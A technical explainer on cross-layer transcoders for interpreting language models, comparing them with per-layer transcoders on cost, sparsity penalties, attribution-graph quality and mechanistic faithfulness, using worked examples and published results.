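JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ contains the vectors that layer-$k$ features write to layer $\ell$. If every matrix with $k<\ell$ were zero, the CLT would be a set of per-layer transcoders.

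Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $c$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 and has already reached 0.995 at an input of 3, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Four strongly active copies cost about $4\lambda$, while one feature that writes to four layers costs about $\lambda$. The crosscoder penalty described earlier adds up decoder lengths instead, so sharing a feature there doesn't lower it.

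### How a chain becomes one edge

Suppose layers 1 to 4 each write "Copenhagen" along the same direction $u$, which has length 1. A "Denmark" feature reads the stream at layer 5, and its encoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with $u$.

| Layer | Length of "Copenhagen" written | Contribution to "Denmark" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8 | 4.0 |

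Per-layer transcoders need four Copenhagen features here. If the token feeds every copy and each copy feeds all the later ones, the graph has 14 edges, with four from the token, six between copies and four to "Denmark". A CLT can instead use one layer-1 feature with an activation of 1 and the decoder vectors $4u$, $u$, $u$ and $2u$. The graph then has two edges, one from the token to "Copenhagen" and one from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark".

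The weight of an edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is now a sum over the layers that the source writes to:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to t}\, e_t.$$

Here $d_s^\ell$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ is the frozen linear map between them through the residual stream and attention heads. In the example, $J$ is the identity and the edge weight is (4 + 1 + 1 + 2) × 0.5 = 4.0, the same total as before. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses sums like this to build graphs for multilingual models.

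The sum includes only the writes from layers before the target's own. A "Denmark" feature that read the stream at layer 3 would receive only the writes from layers 1 and 2, so the edge to it would have a weight of 2.5. One Copenhagen node can therefore have edges of different strengths to similar targets at different depths.

Merging the writes also preserves weak ones, such as the small amplifying writes that ended up in error nodes in the earlier example, because a CLT feature that is already active can supply them.

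Experiments become harder, though, because a feature no longer acts at a single layer. Suppose a researcher adds the Copenhagen feature's decoder vectors to the stream at every layer as the model runs. The layer-2 MLP responds to the "Copenhagen" added at layer 1 by writing its usual 1 unit, but the decoder vector for layer 2 already includes that unit, so it is counted twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. The result depends on the choice of layer, which makes it hard to measure a feature's whole effect.

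### Anthropic's results

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on their 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones had these results:

| Model | Total features | Average active per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

They then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions, without adding error nodes to correct them. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and because errors in early layers could affect everything after them. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched the original less often, and their features scored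 lower on automated measures of interpretability.

The team also published scores for a pair of graphs:

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures are for a single prompt, apparently "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Across 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the average scores, by more than any other change of method the team tried.

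Since long chains lower the replacement score much more than they lower completeness, path length could explain most of the gap. If each step kept 78% of the traceable input, four steps would leave 0.78⁴ ≈ 0.37. At 80% per step, a score of 0.61 corresponds to about 2.2 steps. These step counts are close to the average path lengths of 3.7 and 2.3 that the team reported for the Copenhagen prompt. The calculation is rough, because completeness gives more weight to influential nodes and the path lengths come from a different prompt. Still, it suggests that the CLT's main advantage is having fewer steps at which traceable input is lost, and that it explains individual nodes only slightly better.

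### Replications and a case where per-layer transcoders did as well

A CLT has many more parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so part of its advantage could come from its size. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues controlled for this on GPT-2 in a joint report published in August 2025. They gave the per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and the CLT 32,768, which made the parameter counts roughly equal. On 260 prompts, CLTs generally had better replacement scores for a given number of active features, but per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The order was the same on Llama 3.2 1B.

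The joint report also tested whether simpler designs could capture the same benefit:

| Design | How it differs | Result on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip per-layer transcoder | Adds a linear path from MLP input to output, with no sparsity penalty | Lower reconstruction error, but no clear gain in replacement score |
| Incremental CLT | Features share decoders, and activity accumulates from layer to layer | About equal to per-layer transcoders |
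| Incremental CLT with skip path | Combines the two changes above | About equal to a CLT |
| CLT with tied decoders | Each feature writes the same vector to every layer, apart from learned scaling and offsets | No better than the incremental CLT |

The skip path could in principle carry earlier features forward, as a CLT's extra decoders do, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that it also carries forward earlier layers' errors. On Llama, it gave some advantage, though less than a CLT did. The weak result for tied decoders fits the earlier finding that many features change direction with depth, since one vector can't match a concept that each layer writes in a different direction.

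Another test, in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, used a task whose mechanism was partly known. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. The CLT had 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers and was trained on 100 million tokens. It had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%.

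Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the CLT to find relevant features without the specially designed experiments of the earlier study. Several features promoted larger numbers, but some of these worked only for a narrow range of starting years. One affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in a number from 6 to 14. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't obviously help with the task. Goodfire didn't train per-layer transcoders for comparison, so the study supports using CLTs to find relevant features but doesn't show that they find better ones than per-layer transcoders do.

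Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that splits an image into patches and represents each one as a token. An extra summary token collects information for classifying the whole image. The researchers replaced all 12 MLPs, either for every token or for the summary token only, and measured classification accuracy in percent:

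| Dataset | Original model | Per-layer, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | Per-layer, summary token | CLT, summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

With all tokens replaced, the per-layer transcoders were better on all three datasets. The CLT was ahead on the summary token, by less than half a percentage point on each dataset.

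Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contributed to the CLT's predictions in a related model. For image patches, each layer's own features supplied most of its predicted output, so the CLT had little to share across layers. For the summary token, features from many earlier layers contributed. Language models may be somewhere in between. In Anthropic's CLTs, some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, some wrote to all later layers, and most fell between these extremes. The image study measured accuracy but did not compare attribution graphs, so CLTs could still have shorter paths in image models even where they were less accurate.

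### What a CLT costs

The extra decoders make CLTs expensive. A layer-1 feature in a model with $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder vectors, a layer-2 feature needs $L-1$, and so on. The total number of decoder matrices is

$$L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2},$$

compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. This is $(L+1)/2$ times as many. The number of encoder matrices stays at $L$, so with equal numbers of features, a CLT has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters overall.

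| Model | Layers | Decoder matrices in a CLT | Increase in decoders | Increase in all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 78 | 6.5× | 3.75× |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 136 | 8.5× | 4.75× |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 351 | 13.5× | 7.25× |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 666 | 18.5× | 9.75× |

The residual stream in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 features per layer, a CLT for this model has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself.

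Ameisen and colleagues estimate the training cost for two Gemma 2 models in hours on an H100, a chip widely used in AI data centres:

| Model | Total features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The second run uses about 18 times as much compute as the first. More features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the larger model's extra layers and wider residual stream.

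Anthropic argues that this tradeoff is worthwhile because a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs were better than per-layer transcoders by some measures and comparable by others. The parameter-matched results on GPT-2 are consistent with this. But the argument only considers computation, and CLTs also need more memory and more bandwidth between chips. All the layers of a CLT have to be trained together, whereas per-layer transcoders can be trained one layer at a time.

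*Sparse decoding* can reduce the computation by looking up decoder vectors only for active features, since the others add nothing to the prediction. Draye and colleagues built this into CLT-Forge, their open-source library for training CLTs and drawing attribution graphs. Ordinary matrix multiplication is faster early in training, when many features are active, so the library switches methods once L0 falls far enough. For a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, sparse decoding becomes faster at about 100 active features per token.

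Training a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100s. Storing the model's activations for that many tokens would normally take about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to around 4, but rounding the values introduced an error of 12.5%. Across GPT-2 and Llama, CLTs from the library explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

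Researchers can also use CLTs that others have released instead of training their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two, one for Llama 3.2 1B with 32,768 features per layer and one for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384. *Gemma Scope 2* also contains CLTs, such as the set listed in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the number of parameters, which they haven't tested. A CLT could learn one linear map for each pair of layers and use it for all features, instead of giving every feature its own decoder vector for each later layer. Each feature would then need only one decoder vector, which the maps would convert for the later layers. For the Qwen3-8B example, the 630 maps would have about 10.6 billion parameters, and the total would fall from 94 billion to about 20 billion.

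This could work if most features change in the same way from layer to layer. It would work less well if a layer amplifies "Copenhagen" but not "Texas", because a shared map can't easily treat each of thousands of overlapping features differently. The tied decoders in the joint report performed poorly, but they are a much more restrictive version of this idea, so their results don't rule it out. Demou and colleagues had more success with layer patterns shared among features, but they used crosscoders.

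### Letting the layers share a budget

Choosing how many features can be active at each layer is also difficult, because the layers of a CLT depend on one another. A JumpReLU CLT controls this number only indirectly, through the penalty $\lambda$, and researchers may need several compute-intensive runs to find a suitable value. *TopK* is simpler. It keeps the $k$ most strongly activated features and sets the others to zero, but applying it separately to each layer gives easy and difficult layers the same number of active features.

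In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ranked the features of all layers together. For each token in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, they kept the top 360 features, an average of 10 per layer. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes strongly to many layers ranks higher than one with the same activation that writes to a single layer.

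The comparison covered this method and three others, all of them CLTs with 32,768 features per layer. "Per-Layer TopK" is so named because it keeps exactly 10 features in every layer, not because it is a set of per-layer transcoders. "Cross-Layer BatchTopK" shares one budget across all layers and all the tokens in a training batch.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
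|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The replacement and completeness scores are averages over 100 prompts. Cross-Layer TopK was best on all three measures, but its lead over Per-Layer TopK was only 0.57 percentage points of variance and 0.04 in replacement score. BatchTopK did slightly better during training, with 26.98% of variance unexplained. Outside training there is no batch to share the budget over, so BatchTopK has to use a fixed threshold for each feature. The estimated thresholds were too high, which left fewer features active.

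JumpReLU's poor result conflicts with the joint report, where it was the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2. Tuning may explain the difference. Zhuo and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's, and 41.2% of their JumpReLU features were *dead*, meaning they never activated over about 8 million tokens, compared with 3.2% for Cross-Layer TopK. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sharing the budget between layers than for abandoning JumpReLU.

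Cross-Layer TopK divided the shared budget unevenly across layers. With 10 features in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, rose to more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and fell below 4% in the last layer. With the shared budget, most of layers 10 to 22 had between 12 and 14 active features per token. The number peaked at 14.36 in layer 16 and declined to 0.90 in layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, it had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct under equal budgets.

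Early layers were an exception. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features even though it was easy to reconstruct, probably because early features can help predict the outputs of every later layer. The last layers had few features of their own for the same reason. We would expect this if a CLT replaces late copies with early features, but it doesn't show that all the missing late features would have been copies.

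Moving features out of the last layers also worsened reconstruction there. Cross-Layer TopK reconstructed the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK did, by up to 2.0 percentage points, but the last nine worse, by up to 2.2. Early features evidently couldn't fully replace the late ones.

Fixing the number of active features also makes sparse decoding easier, because the number of vectors to look up is known in advance. On 128 GPUs, it cut the time for a training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. Doubling the number of features per layer improved reconstruction only slightly, lowering the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes that Zhuo and colleagues tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. They have released the weights of their CLT but didn't compare it with per-layer transcoders, so the study doesn't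 show how much repetition CLTs remove in a model of this size.

### What still repeats

A CLT removes a repeat only if an earlier feature can predict what the later layer writes. As in a crosscoder, each feature has the same profile over layers on every token. If layer 4 in the Copenhagen example wrote its 2 units only when the text was about capital cities, the layer-1 feature would be wrong on some tokens no matter what decoder vector it had. Training might then add a second Copenhagen feature that reads the stream at layer 4. This later feature would record a real difference between the layers, whereas *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the copies in per-layer transcoders as versions of one underlying computation.

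Like a crosscoder, a CLT may need two "Texas" features if the model identifies the state immediately on the token "Texas" but infers it only at layer 9 on "Dallas".

CLTs don't prevent feature splitting either, as the narrow greater-than features show. In Anthropic's acronym example, a group for "say a word starting with D" contained six CLT features. Each feature still gets a separate node at every token position where it is active.

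A CLT replaces only the MLPs, but some newer graphs also show attention features as nodes. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool that draws such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The attention features come from a dictionary separate from the transcoders, so "Texas" could appear once as an MLP feature and again as an attention feature. But these graphs can show which features caused attention to move information between positions, which ordinary CLT graphs leave out.

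## Do these fixes hide computation that belongs to particular layers?

These fixes can hide computation that belongs to particular layers. In the 2024 crosscoder note that introduced cross-layer features, Lindsey and colleagues cautioned that the causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Ameisen and colleagues repeated the warning for CLTs in 2025, using the example of a loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features that is missing from the CLT's graph. If the model does alternate between these features, the graph is wrong about how the model works, however well the CLT predicts each layer's output.

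Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for the degree to which a circuit shows the steps that the model actually takes. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because two different mechanisms can produce the same numbers. Training the CLT on a broad range of text and having it predict the output of every MLP, not just the model's final answer, doesn't guarantee it either, though the team hoped this would limit the problem. In a small network with a known circuit, a CLT can be trained on every possible input, predict every layer perfectly and still skip a step.

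### A two-step circuit that a CLT turns into one step

The network comes from Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1. The network has two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and a residual stream but no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

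$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Layer 1 combines them into the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so none of them interferes with the others.

With a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, both pairs differ, so the answer should be true. In layer 0, e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are zero. Layer 1 then gives i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h falls to zero and so does i.

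Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer and a pair of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The layer-1 per-layer transcoder learned the second step. Its encoder had nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h, and it was active only on the four inputs for which the answer is true.

The CLT has no active features in layer 1 on any input. On the input above, its only active feature is in layer 0 and responds to the whole combination of a, b, c and d. The feature's decoder for layer 0 writes e and h, and its decoder for layer 1 writes i. When the answer is false, one or two more features are active, and their negative decoder weights cancel the "true" output. The CLT's eight features together work as a lookup table. Four respond to the combinations that make the answer true, and four detect a false XOR.

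| | Active in layer 0 | Active in layer 1 | Route to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Neurons e and h | Neuron i | Inputs → e and h → i |
| Per-layer transcoders | Features that write e and h | Feature that reads e and h | Inputs → e and h → i |
| CLT | One feature for the whole combination | None | Inputs → combination → i |

The CLT's circuit wrongly predicts what happens if an experimenter deletes e and h from the residual stream before layer 1 reads it. The network computes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes from true to false. The CLT has no route from e and h to i, so according to its circuit the answer should stay the same. Lange and colleagues confirmed that breaking the connection between the two MLPs breaks the network. Layer 1 depends on what layer 0 has computed, so this is not cross-layer superposition, in which two layers build the same feature side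 by side.

One reader objected that a single MLP layer could compute this function, so it might not matter that the CLT used only one layer. Lange replied that a one-layer CLT cannot be faithful here, because the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solved the task, and the real circuit has two separate steps.

Another reader asked for a test on inputs other than +1 and −1, since an unfaithful circuit does most harm when it mispredicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Such a test is easy to work out for a simplified lookup table with one feature for each true combination:

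$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big).$$

The sum of these four features equals i on all 16 ordinary inputs. When a = 1.5 and b = c = d = −1, the network gives e = 1.5 and i = 0.5. In the table, the largest input to any feature is then 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the sum is 0. The table isn't the CLT that Lange and colleagues trained, but it shows how two circuits can agree on every training example and differ on inputs just outside the training set.

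Lange liked the idea of the test but didn't think passing it would prove that a circuit is faithful. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and no test of their answers would tell them apart.

It is less clear how far the toy result applies to language models. A lookup table is practical with four inputs but grows quickly with more. A network that joined $n$ XORs instead of two would need $2n+1$ neurons, while a table of the true combinations would need $2^n$ features.

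| Number of XORs | Neurons in the network | Features in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,576 |

A CLT with 32,768 features per layer couldn't hold the last of these tables in one layer. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger models. But some combinations are much more common than others in real text, and a CLT could learn shortcuts for just those.

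### Why writing to many layers costs so little

Lange and colleagues put the blame on the sparsity penalty. In a CLT, the penalty for a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $n$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{n}.$$

Writing to 16 layers therefore costs 4 units, whereas adding up the lengths would make it 16. The tanh function then flattens even this small increase. With an activation of 1 and $c = 1$, the penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are:

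| Layers written to | Sum of lengths | Joined length | Penalty for one feature, after tanh | Penalty for a separate feature in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.995 | 6.85 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.999 | 12.19 |

Once a feature is active and writes to 16 layers, writing to a seventeenth raises its penalty by less than 0.001, while a new feature for that layer would add a penalty of 0.76.

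In an amplification chain, researchers want one feature to write to several layers. But the penalty is the same whether the feature's later write repeats a concept, such as "Copenhagen", or adds a new one. Suppose the model writes "Dallas" in layers 1 to 3 and computes "Texas" from it in layer 4. The "Dallas" feature can also write "Texas" at layer 4 with almost no added penalty, which avoids the penalty for a separate "Texas" feature. The graph then has one fewer node and no longer shows the step from the city to the state.

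TopK has no sparsity penalty, so a feature isn't penalized for having extra decoder vectors. In the version by Zhuo and colleagues, the extra vectors even help a feature rank among the active ones.

The toy result doesn't fit this argument well, though. The CLT and the per-layer transcoders that Lange and colleagues analysed both had an L0 of about 2, so the shortcut didn't use fewer active features than the faithful circuit. The toy model shows that nothing in the training prevents a shortcut, but it's weaker evidence that saving active features causes one.

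Two properties of real CLTs also make shortcuts harder. First, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and one token position, so it can't use information that attention brings in later. If "Dallas" reaches the final token at layer 8, no layer-1 feature at that token can use it to write "Texas". The toy network has no attention, so all the information is there from the beginning. Second, a CLT feature has a fixed output profile over layers, so a "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" will be wrong wherever the model doesn't make that inference.

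The 2024 crosscoder penalty summed the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors across layers, rather than taking the length of the concatenated vector, and had no tanh. Summing kept the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and brought out features specific to particular layers, or to one of two models being compared. Lindsey and colleagues noted that the concatenated length gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model. CLTs are for building small graphs, so it makes sense that Ameisen and colleagues chose the concatenated length, but this removed a safeguard against hiding layer-specific computation.

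Adding the lengths can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a concept has strengths of 4, 1, 1 and 2 in four layers. Fix the feature's activation at 1, leave out the tanh, and set $\lambda = 2$. The decoder lengths that minimise squared error plus penalty are then:

| Penalty | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of lengths | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
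| Joined length | 3.15 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.57 |

The summed penalty subtracts 1 from every length and removes the two weak writes, so the concept seems to be absent from layers 2 and 3. The penalty on the joined length shrinks all four lengths in proportion, which keeps the pattern. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* reports a similar effect in crosscoders that compare two models, where the summed penalty can make a concept look unique to a fine-tuned model when the original model has it too.

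It is also unclear whether the joined length is the main cause of the problem in CLTs. Jakob Hansen summed the lengths instead when training CLTs for Qwen3 models and saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be the reason. At 16 layers in the example above, tanh(4) is 0.999 and tanh(16) is 1.000, so switching from joined to summed lengths hardly changes the penalty.

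### Early features in real models

If CLTs prefer early features, real ones should have more active features in the first layers than in the last. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. To keep the comparison close, they trained the per-layer transcoders together on the sum of their losses.

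In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. In the per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers. The unevenness therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders rather than from GPT-2's activations.

But a CLT that worked as intended would also have fewer late features, so we can't tell from the counts whether the missing ones were copies or separate steps.

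The pattern also differs between models. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B, the middle layers had the most active features, even with JumpReLU, where the average ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer. The last layers had very few, although with equal budgets about a quarter of the variance there was still unexplained. Features in those layers could have explained more, but training allocated the budget to other layers.

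Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using existing per-layer transcoders and an existing CLT. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, sentences the team wrote and random passages from the internet. The number of prompts is 60 in the study's text but 45 in a figure caption. For each graph, the team added up the positive edges from features in layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, and divided each sum by the total. This share grew steadily with depth for the per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1.

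This sounds dramatic, but part of it follows from how a CLT counts. In the earlier example, where layers 1 to 4 write "Copenhagen" with lengths 4, 1, 1 and 2, the cumulative shares of the input to "Denmark" would be:

| Features up to | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Layer 2 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Layer 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Layer 4 | 100% | 100% |

Both rows of arithmetic describe the same four writes. The CLT assigns all of them to layer 1 because the feature's encoder is there. Merging copies causes a shift towards early layers, so such a shift isn't by itself evidence that steps are missing. The size of the shift in Gemma is harder to explain this way, since it leaves 24 of the 26 layers with almost nothing. The two dictionaries also came from different training runs with different settings, which could account for some of the difference.

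### Two explanations of a memorised licence

More direct evidence comes from a case where the two kinds of transcoder explain the same output differently. The MIT licence, which covers much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase with "sell" almost every time. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model has only memorized the text or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

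In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of features promote the answer. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". Neither group would be enough alone, but "sell" fits both. Some edges also run directly from words specific to the licence to the "sell" group, and these may represent memory. On this reading, the model produces the answer mostly through its ordinary grammar, with a small correction from memory.

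The team checked that the verb-list features weren't specific to the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without them. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. When the researchers steered these features at a strength of −0.7, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same change moved the prediction from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

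The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features. It had a feature for "sell" words and another that was active at every comma in this list of verbs, but these two features got their input mostly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identified single tokens or were active on almost everything. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence and that grammar played no part.

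The tests make the verb-list features fairly convincing. The features respond to text unrelated to the licence, and changing them has a sensible effect on the real model. However, they missed 9 of the 20 verb lists, and finding no false alarms in only 20 controls is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25 of 26, close to the output. Steering there shows that the model can use this direction to choose a verb form, but not how the model normally arrives at that direction when it reads the licence.

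One reader thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed this feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because training favors CLTs that miss features in the middle layers, and said the team was working on more cases. For now, a single missing feature could have several causes. All dictionaries leave some concepts out, and another CLT might have learned this one. Lange and colleagues also allow that the CLT may be right here and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

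Lange mentioned that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences and that the team couldn't yet explain why. This result doesn't fit the theory well, because memorised sequences ought to be the easiest for a lookup table.

### Per-layer transcoders can invent mechanisms too

Per-layer graphs are not a reliable standard for judging CLTs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder on a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons can do this for each number:

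$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned features that matched these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. A faithful transcoder needs three active features for this input, one for each 1. The trained transcoder instead memorised the input, although the network processes it like any other. It learned a single feature that recognised the input and wrote the whole output, and the other three features changed so that they were no longer active on it.

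As in the Boolean network, a lookup replaced the real computation. Here one feature replaces three, so sparsity clearly favours the lookup. How strongly these features form depends on the product of how often the example repeats and how strong the sparsity penalty is.

The MIT licence appears many times in training data, so Olah's result suggests that both kinds of transcoder will exaggerate how far the model has memorised it. The per-layer transcoders nevertheless found general grammar features. Their graph may contain other mistakes, but this known bias would make them less likely to find such features, so the finding is somewhat more believable. The bias also provides a second explanation for the CLT's graph, since the CLT might have memorised the licence because the text is common rather than because CLTs prefer early features.

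Olah argues that there is a limit to how wrong per-layer transcoders can be, because each one predicts a layer's output from that layer's true input, with only one nonlinear step in between. He gives the analogy that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. A CLT also has to match every layer's output, but it can compute each output from a much earlier input. In the Boolean network, the CLT matched the outputs of both layers even though it didn't use the first result to compute the second.

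In practice, per-layer transcoders fall short of this ideal. Shabalin and Piotrowski used six transcoders for Gemma 3 models to compare how the outputs of an MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In late layers, the transcoders matched the MLP less closely than a simpler method that keeps only some of the MLP's own neurons, with a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. The transcoder features that don't duplicate single neurons contributed only about 0.1 to the cosine similarity in most layers.

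Arithmetic is another example. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features for particular combinations of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. These features can predict the right answer on every prompt without showing the geometry the model uses. The problem affects transcoders in general, so going back to one dictionary per layer wouldn't solve it.

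### What perturbation tests found

We can't tell which circuit is right from how well a transcoder matches a model's outputs. In the image model that Chatzoudis and colleagues studied, for instance, CLTs and per-layer transcoders were about equally accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out more generally that two mechanisms with the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful by this standard, even if one corresponds to nothing in the model.

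A better test is to disturb both the original model and its replacement and see whether they react the same way. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 18-layer model. They kept the error nodes in the replacement, so that the two matched exactly before the disturbance, and froze the attention patterns in both. Then they changed the residual stream at one token position by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or changing an earlier feature. They compared the resulting changes in the two models at each later layer.

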